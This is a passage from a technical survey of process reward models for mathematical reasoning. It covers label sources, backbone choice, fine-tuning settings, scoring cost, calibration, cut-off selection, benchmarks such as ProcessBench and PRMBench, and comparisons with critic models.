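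For some tasks, a program can check each step exactly. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) introduces FoVer, which labels steps with Z3 (a solver for logical constraints) and Isabelle (a proof checker). It needs no human labels or repeated calls to a language model.

In the running example, a solver can test whether step 4 follows from step 3 by looking for a value of x that satisfies step 3 but not step 4. It finds x = 14, which satisfies step 3 because 14/35 is 2/5, but not step 4, because 5 × 14 is 70 and 6 × 14 − 7 is 77. Step 4 gets the label 0. Step 5 does follow from step 4, so a solver that checks only this inference would label it 1. Exact checking therefore doesn't settle how to label steps after an error.

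Formal checking also requires formal statements. To check step 2, "The denominator is 3x − 7", someone would first have to translate the word problem into an equation, and a mistake there would produce a wrong label. FoVer avoids this by using only tasks in formal logic and theorem proving. The paper reports that classifiers trained on these labels also improved at judging reasoning in ordinary language. *VeriBound* (2026) derives theoretical bounds on how well PRMs trained this way generalise. Exact labels remove the noise, but the formal tasks never include errors caused by a policy misreading a word problem, so a classifier has to learn to recognise those from other data.

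## Backbone model: size, starting weights and fine-tuning settings

Accurate labels help only if the backbone can learn from them. Developers choose the backbone's size, starting weights and fine-tuning settings. Most published classifiers differ in all three, so few comparisons isolate the effect of a single choice.

### Size

The classifiers in each row below come from the same developers and differ mainly in size. The scores are ProcessBench F1.

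| Classifiers | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Smaller | Larger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 and 72 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 4.8 |
| Skywork | 1.5 and 7 | 36.4 | 42.1 | 5.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, plain Monte Carlo labels | 1.5 and 7 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 4.4 |
| Xie and colleagues, recoveries discounted | 1.5 and 7 | 32.4 | 44.3 | 11.9 |
| Xie and colleagues, disputed labels also replaced | 1.5 and 7 | 39.0 | 57.4 | 18.4 |

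A backbone ten times as large added 4.8 points to the score of Qwen's classifier. Better labels added far more at a fixed size. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter classifiers ranged from 28.9 with Math-Shepherd's labels to 73.5 with filtered ones. A large backbone doesn't make up for a lack of step labels either. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM scored only 38.9 when Zhang and colleagues had it score each partial solution separately.

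The larger Qwen classifier is also stricter. Averaged over the four subsets, it found 71.4% of first errors, compared with 62.7% for the smaller classifier, but accepted only 86.7% of sound solutions, compared with 88.8%. A stricter cut-off for the smaller classifier would also raise the first figure and lower the second, so part of the gain may not come from being better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

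In the best-of-8 test, the score rose from 67.6% to 69.3%. Majority voting reaches 66.2%, so the lead over voting more than doubled, from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Over 80% of the improvement came from two of the seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, and by 6.6 points on MMLU STEM, which has multiple-choice questions on science and technology. The other five changed by less than a point each. Minerva Math and MMLU STEM probably require more factual knowledge than the others, and larger models usually have more of it.

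The benefit of a larger backbone seems to depend on the labels. When Xie and colleagues trained both sizes on plain Monte Carlo labels, the larger classifier led by 4.4 points. When they discounted rollouts that succeeded only by correcting the step, it led by 11.9. Both sizes used the same labels at each of these two stages, so the larger backbone improved more when the labels were cleaned. The gap at the last stage is harder to interpret, because each classifier replaced some of its own training labels and the better classifier probably chose better replacements. Recalculating F1 from the paper's accuracies gives similar gaps of about 5, 10 and 17 points for the three stages.

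These results favour cleaner labels over a larger model for a developer who can make only one of those improvements. The small classifier with the best labels scored 39.0, compared with 30.4 for the larger one with plain labels. Size mattered less for picking solutions. When both classifiers had the best labels, the larger one led by only 1.1 to 1.8 points in best-of-8 tests with four different policies.

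Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2026), tested the widest range of sizes, using seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose quickly with size among the small models and more slowly among the large ones. Their main measure, best-of-N accuracy, can't exceed pass@N, so it would level off near that limit even if larger classifiers kept getting better at judging steps.

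### Starting weights

Developers have built step classifiers from many kinds of model. Lightman and colleagues started from the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict the next token. Xie and colleagues used the base version of Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, while Zhang and colleagues used its instruction-tuned version. Chen and colleagues used the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. Uesato and colleagues started their process reward model from an outcome reward model.

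Math-Shepherd's public dataset provides a natural experiment, because several teams trained classifiers on it with different backbones. These are their ProcessBench F1 scores:

| Trained by | Backbone | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
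| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.8 | 22.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 21.8 |

Mistral-7B is an older, general model, yet the classifier built on it has the highest average. A backbone that is much better at mathematics didn't make up for the weak labels. Compared with the Mistral-based classifier, the first Qwen-based one scores 14.6 points higher on GSM8K but 16.1 points lower on Omni-MATH. The Mistral-based classifier found 14.2% of the errors on Omni-MATH, compared with 4.0% for the Qwen-based one, but passed only 73.0% of the sound solutions.

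The training sets match closely, at about 440,000 solutions each, but the teams may have used different output layers, learning rates and rules for later steps, which could explain some of the gap between the first two rows. The low scores on hard problems are unlikely to be caused by a quirk in one team's code, because *The Weakest Link Tells It All* repeated the Qwen run and got almost the same result on every subset.

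The last two rows are a better-controlled comparison because they use the same data, learning rate and batch size. The Qwen backbone's average was 6.0 points higher, but it is also more than twice as large, so the gain could come from its size, its starting weights or both. The smaller Llama backbone did slightly better on the two hardest subsets. One possible reason is that Math-Shepherd's problems come only from GSM8K and MATH. A stronger backbone may fit the labels on those problems more closely, including wrong steps labelled "correct", without learning to find errors in harder problems.

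In the same paper, the researchers trained both backbones with six methods. Switching from Llama to Qwen added between 1.6 and 7.9 points, depending on the method. The best method beat the worst by 15.8 points on Llama and 12.4 on Qwen. The best was the paper's own method, which learns step scores from final-answer labels alone. It estimates the chance that a solution is wrong as a weighted average of its steps' error scores, giving the highest scores the most weight. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model it scored 37.6, almost 10 points more than an ordinary step classifier on the larger Qwen model. The comparison slightly favours this method because the researchers used ProcessBench's MATH subset to choose one of its settings, although they also used it to choose the cut-offs for three other methods.

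Two of those three cut-offs changed with the backbone. For a classifier trained on labels from tree search, the best cut-off was 0.4 with Qwen and 0.2 with Llama. A developer who changes the backbone should choose the cut-off again.

A model's score as a prompted critic is a poor guide to how well it will work as a backbone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 19.9 on ProcessBench as a critic, below the 32.6 of the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the classifier fine-tuned from it scores 73.5. Among the 72-billion-parameter versions, the mathematics model also scores lower as a critic, at 45.5 against 61.2. The mathematics models may follow a critic's instructions poorly, which stops mattering once fine-tuning gives them a new output layer.

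No published experiment seems to fine-tune the general and mathematical versions of a model on the same step labels, so the value of mathematical specialisation is unknown. The same is true of base and instruction-tuned versions. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning are also untested as backbones. They have learned from many solutions that correct earlier mistakes, which could help, but a step classifier judges each step in a single pass, so it can't write out the long checks these models have learned to produce.

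Fine-tuning an existing reward model should need fewer new labels, because the model already separates some correct steps from wrong ones. But the fine-tuned model can keep the original's faults. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen's classifier further with cross-entropy on balanced pairs, and it still accepted most wrong steps.

### Starting from the policy itself

A developer can also start from the policy whose solutions the classifier will score. A reason to do this is that the policy's hidden states already contain information about correctness. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems. It averaged the hidden states over all tokens in a solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers, and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. Accuracy was about 80%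 at every layer.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, the same Llama model solved 44.6% of 500 MATH problems on the first attempt, so labeling every solution incorrect would give about 55% accuracy. An accuracy of 80% is well above that, but judging a whole solution is easier than finding its first error, so this result doesn't show that a linear layer would make a good step classifier.

Reusing the policy could also take very little extra compute, since a small classifier head can read the hidden states the policy already computes while writing a solution. This requires leaving the policy's weights unchanged, because a fine-tuned copy would need its own pass over the text.

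The main argument against this choice is that the policy and the classifier may be prone to the same mistakes. Suppose a policy often expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7, as in step 4 of the running example. Its weights give that mistake a high probability, and if the classifier starts from those weights, training on the labels has to correct it. A backbone from another model family might not make the same mistake. How much this matters is an open question, since fine-tuning on enough examples of the error could remove the difference.

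A head attached to the policy also becomes outdated when the policy changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read hidden states, during a model's reinforcement learning on code. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint avoided about half of that drop, with the score falling only to 0.792. These probes tracked information in the prompt, not step correctness, but a head that scores steps depends on hidden states in the same way.

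### Learning rates, epochs and extra pretraining

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 further on mathematics before turning it into a classifier. Their dataset, MathMix, has about 1.5 billion tokens of problems, solutions, discussions and synthetic text. About a third is data on grading critiques, which is close to a step classifier's task. The small models trained on a version without that part, for six passes instead of two. They report that this stage improved mathematical reasoning, but that doesn't necessarily make a backbone better at judging steps.

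They chose the classifier's settings using the first tenth of PRM800K, then trained every PRM for two epochs, or passes over the data. The second epoch helped on small datasets and mattered less as the data grew. Training for a few epochs more than two made little difference. Repeated passes are riskier with Monte Carlo labels, because a model is more likely to memorise a wrong label the more often it trains on it. Ding and colleagues saw overfitting when they trained on Monte Carlo labels for more than one epoch.

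The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses one epoch, and Xie and colleagues use one for each stage of their relabelling procedure. *FreePRM* (2025), which trains a PRM without step labels, uses a much higher rate:

| Source | Backbone | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.000001 | 384 |
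| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.000001 | 384 |
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Qwen3-4B | 0.00001 | 512 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.000005 | 1,024 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.000003 | 1,024 |
| *FreePRM* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.0001 | 16 |

*FreePRM* and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* use the same 7-billion-parameter backbone, but their learning rates differ by a factor of 100. Their batch sizes widen the difference, since one pass over 445,000 solutions takes about 1,200 updates with a batch of 384 and about 28,000 with a batch of 16. A learning rate is therefore hard to reuse without knowing the batch size, the amount of data and the method of updating the weights.

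Short trial runs can also be misleading. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stayed flat early in training, then jumped, and then rose slowly. A developer who compared learning rates only during the flat period might wrongly conclude that the learning rate made no difference.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and frozen backbones

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the corrected matrix is

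$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The number $r$ is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 32 its correction has only 262,144, or 1.6% as many. After training, the developer can add the correction to $W$, so scoring a solution costs the same as before.

LoRA saves training memory because the optimiser only has to keep track of the small matrices. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the memory for the text itself. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs for a model of this size. The paper used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA, ten times its rate for full fine-tuning, and describes a higher rate for LoRA as standard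 practice.

An unsuitable learning rate can make LoRA look worse than it is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a classifier that recognises unsafe prompts, using 15 random seeds for each method. Full fine-tuning initially scored about two points higher. After both learning rates were tuned, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which met the paper's test for equivalence within one point. LoRA's scores also varied much less between seeds.

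In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trained policies on rewards from LLM judges, LoRA reached 0.295 with all three reward signals tested, while full fine-tuning rose from 0.296 to 0.317 and 0.330 as the rewards improved. The paper attributes this to the adapters having too little capacity. If the same happens with step classifiers, LoRA could look sufficient on noisy labels but fall behind on clean ones, much as Xie and colleagues' small backbone did. Neither experiment involved a PRM, so a developer would need to compare LoRA and full fine-tuning on the actual step labels, with a separate learning rate for each.

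Freezing the backbone and training only a classification head takes the least compute. A linear head on a hidden state of 4,000 numbers has about 4,000 weights, and the developer can compute the hidden states once and store them. However, the head can use only information that the backbone already represents at the end of each step. Briefly training the head alone could also be useful before full fine-tuning, so that its random starting weights don't disturb the backbone.

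### The cost of scoring a solution

A step classifier needs one forward pass to score a finished solution, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a problem and solution of 1,000 tokens, that gives:

| | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per solution | 14 trillion | 144 trillion |
| Memory for the weights, at 16 bits each | 14 GB | 144 GB |
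| GPU time per solution | 0.1 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| GPU time for 64 solutions | 7 seconds | 74 seconds |

The times are rough estimates that assume an Nvidia A100 running at 40% of its peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Long solutions take somewhat more time per token. The larger model's weights don't fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU at this precision, so it needs at least two.

Scoring a solution takes about as many operations as writing it with a model of the same size, so a 7-billion-parameter classifier adds at most about as many operations as a policy of that size already uses. It usually adds much less time, because reading the whole text at once uses a GPU more efficiently than writing one token at a time. The larger classifier needs ten times as many operations to score a solution as the 7-billion-parameter policy needs to write it.

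The larger classifier therefore takes a lot of compute to improve best-of-N with a small policy. Writing eight solutions with a 7-billion-parameter policy and scoring them with the 72-billion-parameter classifier takes about 1,260 trillion operations. With the same compute, the smaller classifier could choose among about 45 solutions. Qwen's larger classifier gained 1.7 points when both sizes chose among eight solutions, so that comparison did not equalize compute. With a 72-billion-parameter policy, the relative difference in compute is much smaller because writing the solutions already takes so much.

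Backbone size matters less to the total compute if the labels come from rollouts, because generating the rollouts can take more compute than the training itself. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 7-billion-parameter backbone on a 500-token solution takes about 21 trillion operations. If the solution has ten steps and each step gets eight rollouts, the policy has to generate 80 rollouts averaging about 250 tokens each. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, this takes about 280 trillion operations, 13 times as many as the training. Training a 72-billion-parameter backbone on the same solution would take about 216 trillion operations, which is still fewer than generating the rollouts.

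## Judging a trained classifier

A builder can test a trained step classifier in stages, starting with the tests that need the fewest resources. Measuring calibration and per-class accuracy requires only labelled steps held out from training. Testing whether the classifier finds the first error in a solution requires solutions that experts have checked, and Best-of-N testing requires a policy that generates many solutions to each problem.

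### Accuracy on each class

Held-out solutions should come from problems that don't appear in the training data, since a classifier may have memorised the correct steps of a problem it was trained on. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K only after removing its solutions that overlapped with their test set.

Because correct steps are so much more common, the builder should measure accuracy separately for correct and wrong steps.

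Both class accuracies change with the cut-off, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots one class accuracy against the other, and it equals the chance that a random correct step scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports an AUROC of 0.954 for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier on the 16,548 labelled steps of ProcessBench. Despite this high AUROC, the classifier finds only about 63% of first errors, because finding one requires scoring the wrong step below the cut-off and every earlier step above it.

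Testing the classifier on a few hundred steps labelled by people can reveal systematic mistakes it has learned from its training labels. Held-out labels from the same source as the training labels contain the same mistakes, so testing on them doesn't reveal these errors.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.80 are correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses two common measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label. For the first four steps of the running example, it is (0.05² + 0.07² + 0.10² + 0.30²)/4, or 0.027. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct steps. If a bin has 100 steps with an average score of 0.85 and 70 are correct, its gap is 0.15. ECE is the average gap, weighted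 by the number of steps in each bin.

ECE alone can mislead. A classifier that gave every step a score of 0.92, in a dataset where 92% of steps are correct, would have an ECE of 0 but be useless. Its Brier score would be 0.074, which a better classifier could lower.

The usual repair is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on a small labelled set and replaces each score $s$ with

$$s' = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

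The earlier correction for a class weight $w$ is the special case $a = 1$, $b = \log w$. With 100 labelled solutions, Qwen's classifier reached an ECE of 0.012 and a Brier score of 0.051 in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. The same paper also tested a general 27-billion-parameter language model, taking its scores from its next-token probabilities. Scaling cut this model's ECE from 0.211 to 0.015 and its Brier score from 0.122 to 0.058, but its AUROC stayed at 0.940 because scaling didn't change the order of the scores.

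The result also depends on what the score should predict. Park and colleagues treated it as the chance that a policy would finish the solution correctly, and compared it with the success rate of rollouts. Qwen's classifier and the one trained on Math-Shepherd both tended to overestimate success, especially for weak policies and hard problems. This isn't necessarily a fault in Qwen's classifier, since a step can be correct even if a weak policy usually fails after it. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tested a newer correction on solutions from six policies. The correction generally reduced the calibration error of Qwen's classifier, except where the scores were already well calibrated.

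Overestimates matter when the score decides how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is about

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For a target success probability of $C = 0.99$, a score of 0.5 implies that 7 attempts are enough. If the true chance of success per attempt is 0.2, the policy needs 21 attempts, and 7 give only a 79% chance of at least one success.

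Park and colleagues say that ranking doesn't need calibration, because only the order of the scores matters. This is true when the ranking uses the last or lowest step score. But when it uses the product of the step scores, rescaling them, as class weights do, can change which solution ranks higher.

### Setting a cut-off and carrying it over

ProcessBench requires a yes-or-no verdict on each step, so the score cut-off affects the result. Where a classifier had no built-in cut-off, Zheng and colleagues used the one that worked best on GSM8K for the other three subsets. Nikulkov did the same, and also used GSM8K to choose between several ways of comparing a step's score with the previous step's.

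A cut-off that suits short solutions can be too strict for long ones, because each extra correct step is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a lenient cut-off flags 1% of correct steps and 60% of wrong ones, while a strict one flags 5% and 80%. If these rates are the same at every step, the results are:

| Cut-off | Solution length | First errors found | Sound solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
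| lenient | 5 steps, error at step 4 | 58% | 95% | 72.2 |
| strict | 5 steps, error at step 4 | 69% | 77% | 72.7 |
| lenient | 9 steps, error at step 6 | 57% | 91% | 70.2 |
| strict | 9 steps, error at step 6 | 62% | 63% | 62.5 |

A builder who tuned on the short solutions would pick the strict cut-off because it scores half a point higher there, but would lose almost 8 points on the long ones. The lengths are realistic, since ProcessBench solutions average about 5 steps on GSM8K and 9 on OlympiadBench.

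Something like this may have happened to Skywork-PRM-7B, one of the classifiers whose cut-off was tuned on GSM8K. It passed 82.9% of sound solutions on GSM8K but only 31.9% on OlympiadBench. However, a classifier from the RLHFlow project, which had no tuned cut-off, fell from 99.0% to 43.1%, so the choice of cut-off can't explain every such drop.

The effect on Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier is smaller. Its published average is 73.5, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* got 73.0 in a rerun and 72.2 with a cut-off fitted on 100 labelled solutions. A one-point difference between two papers may therefore come from the cut-off. For the judge model that the paper introduces, fitting the calibration and cut-off on 100 solutions moved the average only from 77.0 to 77.2, but F1 fell by 4.2 points on GSM8K and rose by 3.1 on OlympiadBench.

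GSM8K is also a small set to tune on, with 207 flawed solutions and 193 sound ones. If a classifier finds 72% of the errors, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 3 points. The F1 on GSM8K is no longer a fair test once the builder has used it to choose the cut-off. It is safer to choose the cut-off on separate solutions of varied length and difficulty, and to report the result at a cut-off of 0.5 as well.

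Uncertain labels limit how well the benchmark can distinguish between good classifiers. The first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, compared with 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions. The researchers acknowledge that some error locations may be wrong, particularly for the hardest problems.

### Best-of-N and majority voting

Best-of-N comes last because it tests the whole pipeline. It doesn't penalise a classifier for passing a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer, and found reasoning errors in 5.1% of them on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

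A classifier that identifies wrong steps more accurately can even score lower on this test. Suppose a policy generates two solutions to the fraction problem. The first contains the mistake in step 4 but reaches the correct answer, 14, through a second slip. The second contains an error that is harder to detect and ends in a wrong answer. A classifier that detects the mistake in step 4 may choose the second solution and be marked wrong, while one that misses the errors in both solutions may choose the first and be marked right.

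To see how well classifiers catch such cases, Zhang and colleagues took the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. The table shows how often each classifier found the error, averaged over the four subsets, next to its Best-of-8 accuracy:

| Classifier | Errors found behind right answers | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| trained on Math-Shepherd | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels | 22.2% | 65.9% |
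| trained on an LLM judge's labels | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| trained on PRM800K | 38.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 69.3% |

The classifier trained on human labels (PRM800K) found errors ten times as often as the one trained on Math-Shepherd but scored only 0.6 points higher on Best-of-8. Both scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2%. The averages for errors found are slightly distorted because GSM8K's 7 cases count as much as Omni-MATH's 259. Counting every case equally gives the same pattern, with 4% for Math-Shepherd, 33% for PRM800K and 66% for the largest classifier.

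An outcome reward model (ORM) is an even stronger example, because Best-of-8 barely distinguishes it from a step classifier. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM scored 68.9% on Best-of-8, almost the same as the step classifier of the same size. On ProcessBench, the step classifier scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9.

Best-of-N results also depend on how the step scores become one score. These are the Best-of-8 results for two of the classifiers above under three rules:

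| Training labels | Lowest score | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the team's own Monte Carlo labels | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| PRM800K | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

The PRM800K classifier leads by 1.5 points under one rule and trails by 2.0 under another. Neither classifier beats majority voting except under the last-score rule. A fair comparison therefore tests both classifiers on the same sampled solutions and uses the best rule for each, chosen on separate problems. If the lowest score usually falls on the final step, the classifier may be working much like an ORM.

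The two kinds of test still give different results for newer models. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a critic model called TIPS. Training raised the ProcessBench F1 of its 4-billion-parameter backbone from 60.3 to 85.2, but Best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, with a ceiling of 78.1%.

Best-of-N is still a reasonable test for someone who only wants right answers, because it measures that use directly. For that use, Zhang and colleagues' results favor the large ORM over the 7-billion-parameter step classifier. The test should use the same policy and number of solutions as will be used in practice. Best-of-N is not enough when the scores will guide a search, reward a policy during training or show a person where a mistake is.

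Fan and colleagues found that models that judged steps more accurately on AgentProcessBench also tended to judge final outcomes more accurately. Selecting among solutions first by predicted outcome and then by step quality improved results for every model that wrote the solutions. This suggests using both kinds of score to pick an answer.

### PRMBench and newer benchmarks

ProcessBench stops at the first error, so it can't show how a classifier behaves afterwards. PRMBench, released by Song and colleagues in 2025, covers the whole solution. *GPRM* (2026) describes the PRMBench task as finding both the first wrong step and all the wrong steps. The errors fall into three groups, which are roughly simplicity (needless or circular steps), soundness (false or inconsistent steps) and sensitivity (missing conditions or traps). This grouping can show, for example, that a classifier catches bad arithmetic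 but overlooks a missing condition.

According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), language models altered solutions to create PRMBench's errors, and people then checked the results. This lets the benchmark's creators control the type of error, but altered steps may not resemble the mistakes that policies make on their own. Agrawal and colleagues' training method, for instance, helped much more on PRMBench than on ProcessBench.

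ProcessBench and PRMBench scores aren't comparable. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes PRMBench's score as the plain average of two F1 scores, one for solutions with errors and one for solutions without. A high score on one can therefore offset a low score on the other, which ProcessBench's harmonic mean largely prevents. The paper also leaves out classifiers trained on PRM800K, because PRMBench's solutions come from that dataset.

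VisualProcessBench adds problems with images. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that it has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 human step labels. The paper leaves neutral steps out of the score but counts every other step, including those after an error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) follows the benchmark's rule of using one cut-off per model across all five problem sources, chosen to maximize overall F1. This avoids carrying a cut-off over from the easiest subset, but the final score is slightly optimistic if the builder chooses the cut-off on the same solutions used for scoring.

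Other benchmarks cover assistants that act over several turns. Agent Error Bench, from 2025, uses simulated household tasks, a simulated online shop and GAIA's research questions. The model has to find the earliest critical error and, in a harder version, also name the part of the assistant responsible. AgentProcessBench, which has human-labelled tool-use steps, is much harder for current judges than ProcessBench. TIPS found the correct first-error position in 49.1% of its cases with the same 4-billion-parameter backbone that scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, although the two measures differ. Fan, Cong and colleagues suggest that an assistant can fail because it skipped an action or gathered too little evidence, even when no single step is clearly wrong.

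### Step classifiers against critic models

GenPRM, a critic model from 2025, was the strongest early evidence that a small critic could replace a large step classifier. Its developers reported that the 7-billion-parameter version beat Qwen's 72-billion-parameter classifier on ProcessBench. In Fan, Cong and colleagues' comparison, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 77.6, just below the classifier's 78.3. The two evaluations may have used different numbers of critiques per solution, since a critic can write several and take a majority vote. Zheng and colleagues, for example, allowed open critic models eight attempts per solution.

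The comparison, from September 2026, includes these ProcessBench scores:

| Model | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniversalPRM-7B | step classifier | 85.8 | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step classifier | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | trained critic | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | prompted critic | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | prompted critic | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
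| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | trained critic | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | prompted critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best critics are now clearly more accurate than the best published step classifiers, and their lead is larger on hard problems. TIPS beats the large Qwen classifier by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 8.9 on Omni-MATH. But writing an analysis isn't enough by itself. Two of the strongest prompted models lead the classifier by only about a point, and TIPS's backbone scored 60.3 before training.

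The share of the lead that comes from writing is less certain, because the Qwen classifier dates from January 2025 and uses an older backbone. Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SCAN's cleaned Monte Carlo labels, and it scored 61.7. TIPS scored 77.7 with the same backbone, but its labels were also different. In another test, the untrained backbone scored 63.8 when it wrote out its reasoning and 47.5 when it gave only labels. This comparison isolates the effect of writing for a prompted model, but a step classifier has training that this model lacked.

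A judge can also do well without writing anything. The 26-billion-parameter judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* averaged 77.2, against 72.2 for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier under the same protocol. This is weak evidence against step classifiers in general, because the paper comes from the company that built the judge, and the judge is almost four times as large as the classifier. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter version also has a higher published score.

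Critics need more compute mainly because they generate text. The instruction-tuned version of TIPS's backbone wrote about 1,830 tokens per solution. For a problem and solution of 1,000 tokens, reading the text and writing the critique takes about 23 trillion operations, compared with 14 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter classifier and 144 trillion for a 72-billion-parameter one. On this count, a small critic needs less compute than a large classifier of similar accuracy.

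The classifier is still much faster for a single solution. A 4-billion-parameter critic reads about 8 gigabytes of weights from memory for each token it writes. An Nvidia A100 can read roughly 2 terabytes per second, so each token takes 4 milliseconds and the critique takes over 7 seconds. The 7-billion-parameter classifier needs about 0.1 seconds. Processing many solutions together narrows the gap, because one read of the weights serves all of them.

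The delay matters most during a search. Comparing four candidates at each of eight steps requires the critic to write 32 critiques, totaling up to about 59,000 tokens. A classifier can cache its computation for earlier steps and process only the new ones. It also gives each candidate a graded score. TIPS outputs only a 0 or 1 for each step, so ranking two candidates with the same label requires further critiques.

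## Solutions from models the classifier was not trained on

A step classifier often has to judge solutions unlike those in its training data. The problems may be harder or cover a new subject, or the policy may be stronger or write in a different style. These shifts often occur together, but they cause different failures and need different remedies.

### Harder problems

A high score on easy problems is a poor guide to performance on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one classifier on hard Monte Carlo labels for solutions to about 500,000 problems. They trained another on the human labels of PRM800K, which covers only problems from MATH. These are the ProcessBench results:

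| Subset | Monte Carlo: errors found | Monte Carlo: sound solutions passed | Monte Carlo: F1 | Human labels: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.1% | 90.2% | 77.0 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 35.2% | 65.8% | 45.8 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.2% | 28.0% | 17.9 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 13.3% | 41.9% | 20.2 | 44.3 |

The Monte Carlo classifier scores 8.8 points higher than the classifier trained on human labels on GSM8K, but 24.1 points lower on Omni-MATH. It misses errors on the hard problems and also rejects most of the correct solutions, whereas the classifier trained on human labels accepts 86.1% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions.

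Longer solutions explain little of this. The Monte Carlo classifier passed 90.2% of GSM8K solutions, which average about 5 steps, and this implies a false alarm on about 2% of correct steps. OlympiadBench solutions average nine steps, so at that rate the classifier would pass 83% of them, but it passed only 28.0%. The same calculation for the classifier trained on human labels predicts 92%, much closer to its actual 87.3%.

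The labels are a more likely cause, because rollouts on hard problems often fail even after a correct step. A classifier trained on such labels partly learns to recognise steps from which the rollout model is unlikely to reach the correct answer. This does little harm on GSM8K, where rollouts usually succeed after a correct step, but on Omni-MATH they would fail after many correct steps.

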